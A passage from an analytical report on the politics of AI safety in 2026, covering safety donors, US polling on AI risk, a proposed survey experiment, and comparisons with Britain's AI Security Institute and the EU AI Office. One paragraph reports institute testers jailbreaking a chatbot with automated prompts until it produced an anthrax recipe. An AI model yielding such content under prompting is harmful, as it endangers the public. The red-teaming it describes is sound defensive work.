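The sums could soon be much larger. In *The Flood*, written in the summer of 2026, Leicht predicted that many AI company employees would become very rich when their companies went public, and that many would want to spend the money on politics. Anthropic's stock market debut that autumn brought that spending closer.

Leicht supports AI safety and wants more political spending on it, but he thinks the money could damage the cause if it "flows too narrowly and visibly". Washington has only a few safety groups with experienced political staff, so he expects new donors to give to those few, which will then grow, build a record and attract still more money. He says these groups have already committed to one strategy, which includes resisting preemption, so a politician who cares about AI risk but disagrees with that strategy will face a rich opponent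 instead of an ally. He expects others to see a single bloc of AI millionaires trying to buy policy, and to organise against it.

The clearest evidence that concentrated, highly visible spending can backfire comes from the other side's well-funded network, Leading the Future, which defeated Bores. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman withheld his second $25 million. NDTV Profit reports that the network's role in the race mobilised AI safety advocates. Leicht adds that high-profile industry spending had led some candidates to avoid talking about AI, which hurts anyone who wants AI legislation.

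There is less sign that safety money had provoked a similar reaction by December. Lasher rebuffed both companies equally. The officials who attacked effective altruism in September complained about regulation and values, not Public First's advertisements. Still, Public First spent more than its rival by its own count, and most of its donors were hidden. It also sometimes made enemies on the left. In North Carolina it spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her primary against a progressive challenger. Voters who distrust AI companies may see little difference between Anthropic's money and OpenAI's.

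The case for spending anyway starts with Leading the Future's plan to spend again in 2028. If safety donors stayed out, a legislator considering an AI bill would know that opponents might spend $8 million against her and that nobody would spend money to defend her. Kovacevich describes Public First's message to such legislators as a promise that they can count on its support. The Bores race made that promise believable, even though he lost.

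Blocking a law in Congress is also easier than passing one. Supporters of a safety bill need majorities in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, while opponents need to stop it at only one of these steps. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded supporters of the 60-vote requirement after the election. Safety donors therefore need many more allies than the industry does, including Republicans who would not work with Bernie Sanders.

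Leicht proposes having more organisations, with different allies and different views on questions such as preemption, so that no single group's mistakes discredit the whole cause. He also hopes that well-spent money could help presidential candidates in 2028 find sensible language and policies on AI before populists in both parties define the debate. His plan would reduce the power of groups like Public First and give politicians more than one kind of safety advocate to work with. It would do less to reduce suspicion of the donors, since new groups funded by Anthropic shares would still depend on wealth from one AI company.

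## Opinion surveys and experiments

Almost no candidates in 2026 ran for or against AI safety organisations, so the election results are poor evidence of what the public thinks of them. Pollsters could ask about these organisations directly, but most have asked about the dangers of AI or the companies that build it. A voter may fear AI and distrust Sam Altman, yet have no opinion of METR because she has never heard of it. Support for safety advocates could even fall while fear of AI rises.

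### Who has heard of effective altruism

Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the effective altruism movement, surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. About 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism. But 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had invented, so evidently many respondents were guessing. The researchers asked those who said they understood effective altruism to explain it. From the answers, they estimated that only 1–2% of adults really knew of the movement, and about 1% or fewer on a stricter reading.

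The movement's institutions were also little known. About 4% of adults said they had heard of Open Philanthropy, compared with 59% for the Gates Foundation. About as many people said they had heard of William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, as said they had heard of a made-up person.

Among the one or two per cent of respondents who knew the movement, 65–70% viewed it favourably and 20–28% unfavourably. That group is only about 55 to 110 people, so these shares could easily be wrong by ten points.

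The researchers also showed people who had not heard of effective altruism a short description of it as a community that uses evidence to find the best ways of doing good, mostly by supporting work on global poverty, factory farming and long-term risks such as AI. Of these people, 57% were positive, 36% neutral and 7% negative. In the first wave of the survey, reported in Rethink Priorities' *Pulse 2024*, 64% were positive and 9% negative. Republicans had one of the largest drops in positive answers. In 2025, 50% of them were positive, compared with 67% of Democrats.

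This was technically a fall in public support, but it came more than a year before the September 2026 campaign. The respondents had only just learned that the movement existed, so they could not have been reacting to anyone's job in government. The description was also kinder than a critic's would be, since it left out the movement's donors, its links to AI companies and many members' wish to slow AI down.

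No pollster appears to have published a comparable measurement since September 2026. Awareness has probably grown, because AFP reports that the movement drew public attention after a series of warnings about AI risks, but it started from almost nothing. In spring 2026 Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme for people who make online content about AI safety, told Transformer that most of the public's response to the field was "Who are you guys?"

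Transformer also argues that the public can hardly distinguish AI safety from effective altruism. If only one or two people in a hundred know what effective altruism is, that confusion must mostly affect politicians, journalists and technology workers.

### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

Americans' fear of AI is much better documented. In May 2023, 61% believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Later polls have ranged from about a quarter to about three-quarters, depending on the question.

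The best-known figure comes from a poll that Politico commissioned in September 2026. Public First, a London research firm that shares its name with Brad Carson's political network, surveyed 2,064 adults online. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Many headlines quoted the total, 63%, which combines people with very different views.

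Other surveys asked about a stronger belief and got lower figures. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, presented a poll for the magazine The Argument that counted respondents who called extinction likely. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos that measured how many saw a high risk. By contrast, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how many were concerned that future systems "could potentially" threaten human survival, which requires much less certainty.

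| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Sample | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| David Shor | After Coxon's resignation | Voters | At least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival | 64% |
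| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Adults | At least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos | October | Adults | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |

Few of these people vote on the issue. In The Argument's poll, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. They may not have thought much about their answer, or they may doubt that their vote could change anything. Shor's figures also put AI low, at 22nd of 39 issues, even after Coxon's warning.

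Majorities in both parties already agreed with much of what safety organisations want on regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. According to its summary, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

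People also distrusted the companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. This distrust could hurt a safety advocate at Anthropic and help one who wants the state to control Anthropic, so it doesn't measure what people think of safety advocates in general.

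The Politico poll more directly addressed the critics' accusation that AI companies spread fear for profit. According to *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, about half of respondents thought that executives sincerely believed their warnings about extinction. Another 26% called the warnings a marketing strategy to make AI products seem more powerful. Many Americans therefore distrust these executives but believe they are frightened. The question did not cover regulatory capture, so the answers are only indirect evidence about David Sacks's charge.

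### Before and after the September campaign

Forlini wrote that sentiment against AI seemed to have grown since the administration began attacking effective altruism, and cited Politico's 63% figure. That poll cannot support the claim. It ran from 13 to 15 September, and some respondents answered before the attacks began on 14 September with the Pentagon's slogan and Trump's remark about a hoax. Showing growth would also require an earlier result for the same question.

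Three pollsters did repeat a question.

| Question | Before the campaign | During or just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac) | 55% more harm, March 2026 | 53%, September |
| Is AI having a negative impact on society? (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% yes, August | 39%, September |
| How does AI rank among 39 issues? (Shor) | 29th, by June | 22nd, after Coxon's resignation |

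The first two hardly moved. If the August sample was about as large as September's, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points in the Reuters/Ipsos figures. The big change in Quinnipiac's series came earlier, well before the administration began its campaign. The share expecting more harm rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Trend tables from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) show smaller rises over the same months, including one from 69% to 74% in the share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

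Only the issue's importance jumped. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Shor said that it had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Mowshowitz welcomed the change but doubted that the public's hostility to AI would stay as strong once people paid more attention to the subject.

Even this jump is not evidence that the attacks on effective altruism backfired. Coxon's and Amodei's warnings came only days before the attacks, so nearly everyone who heard the attacks would also have heard the warnings. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Public anxiety may also have prompted the attacks, since Forlini herself describes them as an attempt to discredit anxiety that already existed.

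The attacks on AI safety organisations did not visibly reduce public concern about AI. Shor found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI, even after reminding respondents of the risk from China.

#### Did the parties move apart?

In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported that 84.2% of Republicans, 85.2% of Democrats and 86.8% of independents considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Two months later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. The Wisconsin figures include people who considered AI only somewhat risky, so the difference between the two surveys is not good evidence that the campaign turned Republicans against the idea of AI risk.

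The difference in wording could explain all of this. Nearly everyone thinks AI is somewhat risky, so a question with that threshold hides differences in how strongly people feel. The parties already disagreed on other questions before September. In the spring, Annenberg found a 24-point gap between them on regulation. A Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 voters, published in May, found that about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Nationalist critics of Amodei's plan for global cooperation were therefore appealing to an existing Republican preference.

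Democrats' views may also have been changing while Republicans' views stayed the same. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that two-thirds of Democrats were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment in an AP poll published on 16 September, up from about half in 2025. The first attacks came too shortly before the poll was published to explain a change of that size.

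Polls from September and October give mixed results on whether fear of AI differs by party. In the Politico survey, the same share of Trump and Harris voters, 17%, thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In October's ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Only polls that repeat the same question and report results by party could show whether that gap was new.

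### How wording changes support for a slowdown

A poll in September 2026 found 48% support for stopping AI development, and a later poll that month found 30%. The two polls offered respondents different answer options, so the drop probably does not reflect a change in public opinion.

In Politico's poll, respondents chose between two positions. As Cumhuriyet summarises them, one was that AI was already good enough and companies should pause its development to reduce the risks, and the other was that development should continue because advanced AI could bring important benefits. Respondents preferred a pause by 48% to 31%, and the rest did not know. Among Harris voters, 58% chose a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters.

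In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, 30% of respondents wanted to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 47% wanted to slow down for the same purpose, 14% wanted to keep the current pace and 5% wanted to speed up, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report. Many people who would choose a pause over no change apparently prefer a slowdown when it is an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

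Campaigners and their opponents could both cite the Quinnipiac poll accurately, the former by reporting that 77% want to slow or stop AI and the latter by reporting that 70% did not choose to stop it. Comparing the poll with Politico's is an imperfect test of wording because the samples also differed. A pollster could measure the effect of wording alone by randomly giving half of one sample the two options and the other half the four.

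Sponsors can word poll questions to their advantage. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, polled 1,978 registered voters in November 2025. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) reported that 75% wanted a single national policy on AI development. Voters who want one strict national law could say yes to this, as could voters who want Congress to override state rules, so the result is weaker evidence of support for preemption than it sounds.

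Safety groups are also tempted to produce polls that support their case. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". That condition gives respondents a reason to expect harm, so their answers are not a forecast of what will happen. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, reported in *New Polling* (2026) that 55% of voters in states with close Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks, while 19% were more excited about its growth. Neutral pollsters have found similar pessimism, so the figure is believable despite its source.

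Questions about competition with China show why it can be useful to make respondents choose between priorities. TechNet found that 69% of voters worried about other countries moving faster on AI, and Quinnipiac found that 69% of Americans thought it important to keep competing with China. But when Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73% put safe and responsible development first and 23% put staying ahead of the world first. Most people seem to agree with the administration that competition matters, but not with its conclusion about speed.

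### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

In 2023, AI ethics researchers complained that safety advocates were drawing attention away from present harms such as biased software. The journal Nature made the same complaint that year under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply that takes existential risk seriously, notes that The Washington Post soon published a similar article, in which critics compared claims about an AI apocalypse to a religion.

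*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one version of the complaint, in which talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. The first step may get cause and effect wrong, because ChatGPT could have produced both the investment and the fear. The second step also needs support, since a company with more money could spend some of it on reducing present harms. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could be a real distraction.

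Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether these narratives distract ordinary readers from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and balanced the samples by ideology and gender.

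The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style the same, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

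If the critics were right, people who read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than people who read nothing. The table shows the average difference between the two groups. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, which was necessary because the study had 69 preregistered hypotheses.

| Rating | February | May | June |
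|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The warnings made people more afraid of extinction, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. When the June participants used a ten-point scale instead, the rise of 0.31 was not significant after correction. Most of the effects on concern about immediate harms were positive, so reading about extinction seems, if anything, to have made some people a little more worried about AI in general.

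The critics' best evidence is the May result of −0.42, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction (P = 0.051). But the larger June experiment repeated the question and found a small change in the opposite direction. The published June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a slight distraction effect but not with one as large as May's.

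Public opinion in autumn 2026 looked much the same after weeks of real headlines about extinction. In October's ABC poll, 73% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers and 65% a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, each about twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) had reported similar priorities in a Fox News poll that April, when 63% of voters said AI hurt privacy and 13% said it helped.

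However, the ethics researchers were mainly worried about Congress. A participant in an experiment can give two dangers high ratings without choosing between them, but a senator who spends an hour on extinction has one hour less for civil rights. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, makes the same distinction. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but says that they leave open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. Records of hearings, grants and staff time would be better evidence of institutional effects than another survey of readers.

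### An experiment on access

Hoes and Gilardi varied what the headlines warned about, but not who issued the warning, which party they belonged to or who paid them. Rethink Priorities described the ideas of effective altruism without mentioning its members' posts in government. Neither study can therefore show whether people turn against an AI rule or its supporters when they learn that a safety advocate helped write the rule from inside an institution.

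A survey experiment could test this. Every participant would read about the same bill, which would require outside audits of the most powerful AI models, and about the same specialist who helped to draft it. The researchers would randomly change three details:

- **Access:** the specialist either sent the proposal from an outside organisation or worked on it inside a senator's office.
- **Money:** the text either leaves out who paid the specialist or names the payer, who could be a donor worried about extinction, an AI company or the Senate itself.
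- **Party:** the bill's sponsor is a Republican, a Democrat or a senator whose party the text does not give.

Participants would then say whether they supported the bill, whether they trusted the specialist and whether Congress should ban such arrangements. Any difference in answers between the inside and outside versions would be the effect of access, because everything else about the bill would stay the same. If support fell only when the text named a donor, people would be objecting to money. If support fell only among Republicans who read about a Democratic sponsor, they would be objecting to the other party. A second bill that loosened the rules on AI, drafted by an equally well-placed specialist, would show whether people disliked access itself or only access for a cause they opposed.

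The experiment would need about 3,100 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in support between the inside and outside versions. It would need about four times as many to detect a five-point difference in that effect between Republicans and Democrats.

The experiment would also overstate the effect in ordinary life, because participants would read about a staffing arrangement that most voters never hear of. The people who complained about RAND's grant or removed Collin Burns were legislators and officials who follow such matters closely. Researchers could run a version with congressional aides and state legislators, but would struggle to recruit enough to detect anything but a very large effect.

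## Comparison with Britain and the European Union

In August 2025, Britain's then prime minister, Keir Starmer, made Jade Leung his adviser on AI. Leung was one of the co-founders of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Senator Ted Cruz had complained about nine months earlier. According to BusinessCloud, she had also worked on governance at OpenAI. American critics treat careers like hers as evidence of a network, but her appointment caused no public row like those over Paul Christiano and Collin Burns in Washington.

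Britain and the European Union have each given safety researchers at least as much institutional access as the United States has, which makes them a good test of whether access alone causes a backlash.

### Sunak's recruits

Britain began recruiting in 2023 under a Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak. His government gave £100 million to a new taskforce on advanced AI and chose as its head Ian Hogarth, an investor who had written that April that the world must slow the race to "God-like AI". The taskforce's advisers included Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now warns of its dangers. Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, was vice-chair of the advisory board. Henry de Zoete led AI strategy from Downing Street, according to his official biography.

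In November 2023 Sunak hosted a global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). He did not propose a law. The week before, he had said in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate." Safety researchers gained a well-funded institute, but it could not order companies to do anything, so the industry had little reason to fight them.

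### Early criticism in the press

Some journalists did object. The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, examined the outside interests of the people around the taskforce in its report *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023). Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) presented the findings with "the Spectre of Effective Altruism" in its headline. It alleged that David Krueger, one of the taskforce's researchers, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. It also noted that Christiano had once worked for OpenAI. The department in charge did not answer when The Citizens asked whether he still had a financial interest there.

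The question about Christiano was a fair one to put to a government that was about to test OpenAI's models. The figure for Krueger is harder to interpret because the article doesn't break it down, and academic grants usually pay for students and equipment as well as the researcher's time. Much of the article is about companies rather than effective altruism. It describes Google's grants to Mila (Bengio's institute in Montreal) and investments in Clifford's firm by two of DeepMind's founders.

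The libertarian magazine spiked was blunter. Its article *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) said "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and blamed "tech-bro advisers" for persuading the government to take apocalyptic warnings seriously. Others mainly disliked the summit. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, reported complaints about a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden" agenda, though he thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead.

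Access therefore did provoke a reaction in Britain. The articles appeared within months of the appointments and criticised the people appointed, so their timing and stated reasons link them to access more clearly than those of the American attacks of September 2026. They came from both the left and the right, but no major party adopted their criticism, and the institute opened as planned.

### From thirty researchers to more than a hundred

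An early version of the AI Security Institute's website listed over 30 technical staff. A later version lists over 100, including senior recruits from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The government pays them less than AI companies would. Mint's *AI oversight* gives the institute's annual budget as about £66 million. In February 2026 the institute announced funding for 60 outside alignment projects, so it now also finances the kind of research that had long depended on private donors.

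Much of the staff's work is attacking AI models to find their weaknesses. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a republished New York Times report, describes four experts sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. Staff report what they find to the companies, which try to fix it. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing.

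The UK AI Security Institute's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers are voluntary, but Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, as saying that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work.

The people who ran the institute came mostly from government. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, had worked in the prime minister's private office and on Brexit, according to the official page *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that a former head of AI at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, temporarily replaced him in 2025. These backgrounds would have made it harder for a critic to portray the whole institute as part of the effective altruism movement.

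### A new name and a narrower remit

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced a new team on criminal misuse and closer work with the defence and intelligence agencies. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". On the same day the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI for economic growth.

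Despite its new name, the British institute moved closer to the safety movement's priorities when it dropped bias from its work, because bias was the main concern of the ethics researchers who had criticised the movement. The timing, soon after Trump's return to office, suggests that Kyle had Washington in mind. But he still wrote in a letter to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He also said that the institute's work would not change. By contrast, the American renaming that June replaced safety with innovation as the stated purpose.

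### The institute under Labour

The institute thus survived a change of governing party, as did some of the people behind it. De Zoete had advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and had been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Brexit (Trendall, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, 2026). Labour still hired him in March 2026. It made him the institute's director that August (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026).

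Leung was the institute's chief technology officer when Starmer appointed her as his AI adviser. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* states that she would report directly to him. No one from an AI safety organisation held an equivalent position under Trump.

By late 2026 the AI Security Institute had direct access to a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. It gave him its view of the danger from AI in a letter of 29 November, published the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). Burnham read part of the letter's conclusion to MPs: "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute stressed that it was highly uncertain about this, but it was more confident that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global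 action*.

Burnham said that controlling AI would be the main aim of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that he wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027. The letter may well have influenced him, since AI had seemed peripheral to his plans when he took office in July. However, a cyberattack had forced some services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and Burnham said the attack had used AI tools. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who credits both the attack and the letter with prompting Burnham to act, and faults him only for taking so long.

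Other critics also want the institute or the government to do more. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) calls the institute highly effective but warns that it depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The campaign group ControlAI wants a regulator with the power to license developers. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), published on the Labour website LabourList, praises the institute but asks for an international ban on superintelligence.

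In October 2026, British ministers promised to amend a cyber security bill to cover loss of control over AI and the reporting of serious AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Binding duties would impose costs on companies, so they would test British tolerance of safety advocates more than a laboratory has.

### Matt Clifford and Anthropic

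Britain had one dispute over access in 2026 that led to someone losing a post. Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. On 2 September Anthropic announced that he was joining the company, and he intended to remain as ARIA's chair.

Two days later Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called Clifford's job at Anthropic a "global lobbying role" and said that combining it with chairing ARIA was "a clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government would stop him from sharing commercially valuable information. Clifford decided to resign from ARIA on 6 September. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that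 Onwurah thought questions remained.

The science minister's reply shows that officials had tried to make the arrangement work. McDonald (2026) wrote that they learned of the job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August, including Clifford's withdrawal from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. He would stay until 6 November under stricter terms that ruled out any partnership between ARIA and Anthropic before then.

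In this case, the complaint was about a company gaining access to the state. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, objected that British start-ups would have to compete with a well-connected lobbyist who was supposed to be their champion against American dominance. The same objection would have applied if Clifford had joined Meta. Burns, the nearest American equivalent, had already left Anthropic when he lost his government post, whereas British officials were at first willing to let Clifford hold his government and Anthropic jobs at the same time.

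### Washington holds back the models

The most serious threat to the institute in 2026 came from the Trump administration. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not supply its Mythos 5.1 model, and Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* that the company had declined to submit a model twice in a month.

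The administration gave a reason other than effective altruism for the request, which came in the same month as the officials' campaign against the movement and could have extended that campaign abroad. A senior official said that the models came from "American companies" and that the administration's policy was to conduct such reviews of every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He did not mention who worked at the institute. The administration had already restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models that year, which also points to concern about security or commercial advantage.

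British politicians defended the institute's access. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, pressed Burnham in the Commons about the missing model. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he admitted that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about whether such access would last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

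### Experts who drafted Europe's code

The European Union gave its experts a role closer to writing law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up an AI Office in 2024 to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Career officials run it, and the EU budget pays its staff. The Act gave it powers that the British institute lacks, including to demand documents and, from August 2026, to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

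The Act also provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers. If they think a model poses a serious risk across the EU, they can send the office a formal alert, but they cannot restrict the model themselves.

The clearest case of access for safety advocates was the drafting of the code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act. In September 2024 the AI Office named 13 outside experts to chair the drafting. Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and one of his vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped to set up Britain's institute. A vice-chair of the group on companies' internal governance, Markus Anderljung, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Cruz wanted to investigate. Others had no obvious tie to the movement, including Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament.

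Nearly a thousand participants commented on the drafts, and the Commission published the final code in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The chairs therefore had more say over the details of binding rules than almost any fellow in Congress.

#### What the objectors wanted

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act's main obligations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, which Bengio and Anderljung had worked on.

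Governments objected on similar grounds, complaining about burdens on innovation rather than the chairs' beliefs or funders. France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, partly to protect companies such as Mistral. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

Civil society groups' complaints about access were mostly about the companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, argued that the largest developers had privileged contact with the drafters. Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process because it thought the drafts neglected the threat to reliable information. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, also caused a row by arguing against strict rules while holding shares in Mistral.

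Effective altruism had European critics. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch argues in a position paper that the movement and longtermism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions and the politics allied with them, "especially from the current US administration". Trump's officials make the opposite criticism, that the movement is an enemy of the American technology industry rather than part of it.

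Safety groups were also open about their role in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* describes the institute as one of the leading voices on AI policy in Brussels. If anyone campaigned to remove Bengio or Anderljung because of such connections, it never became as large a public dispute as the one over Christiano.

### The three cases side by side

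| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of access | Fellows in Congress and agencies; almost no senior posts by late 2026 | A state laboratory with over 100 technical staff; an adviser to the prime minister | Chairs who drafted a code; a panel that can raise alerts |
| Who pays | Private donors pay many fellows | The government | The EU pays officials; the chairs kept their outside jobs |
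| Party alignment | A Republican administration attacks a mostly left-wing movement | Conservatives founded the institute; Labour kept it | No single party governs |
| Economic stake | Home to most of the leading developers | Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner | Mistral, and many companies that use AI |
| Main reaction | Sanctions on a supplier, a removal from office, attacks by name | Hostile articles in 2023; a conflict-of-interest dispute in 2026 | Lobbying against the rules; Meta's refusal to sign |

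Britain is the most useful counterexample to the idea that backlash simply increases with access. Its safety researchers gained a larger and more senior role than their American colleagues did, and no party turned against them. Their access grew without a matching rise in hostility. The harshest attacks on effective altruism in Whitehall date from 2023, when the taskforce was small, and the complaints of late 2026 were mostly that the institute had too little power.

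The European case suggests that the power to impose costs on companies matters more. Companies lobbied hardest against the rules of the EU body that could fine them. They have mostly cooperated with the British institute, which can only test AI models and publish its findings.

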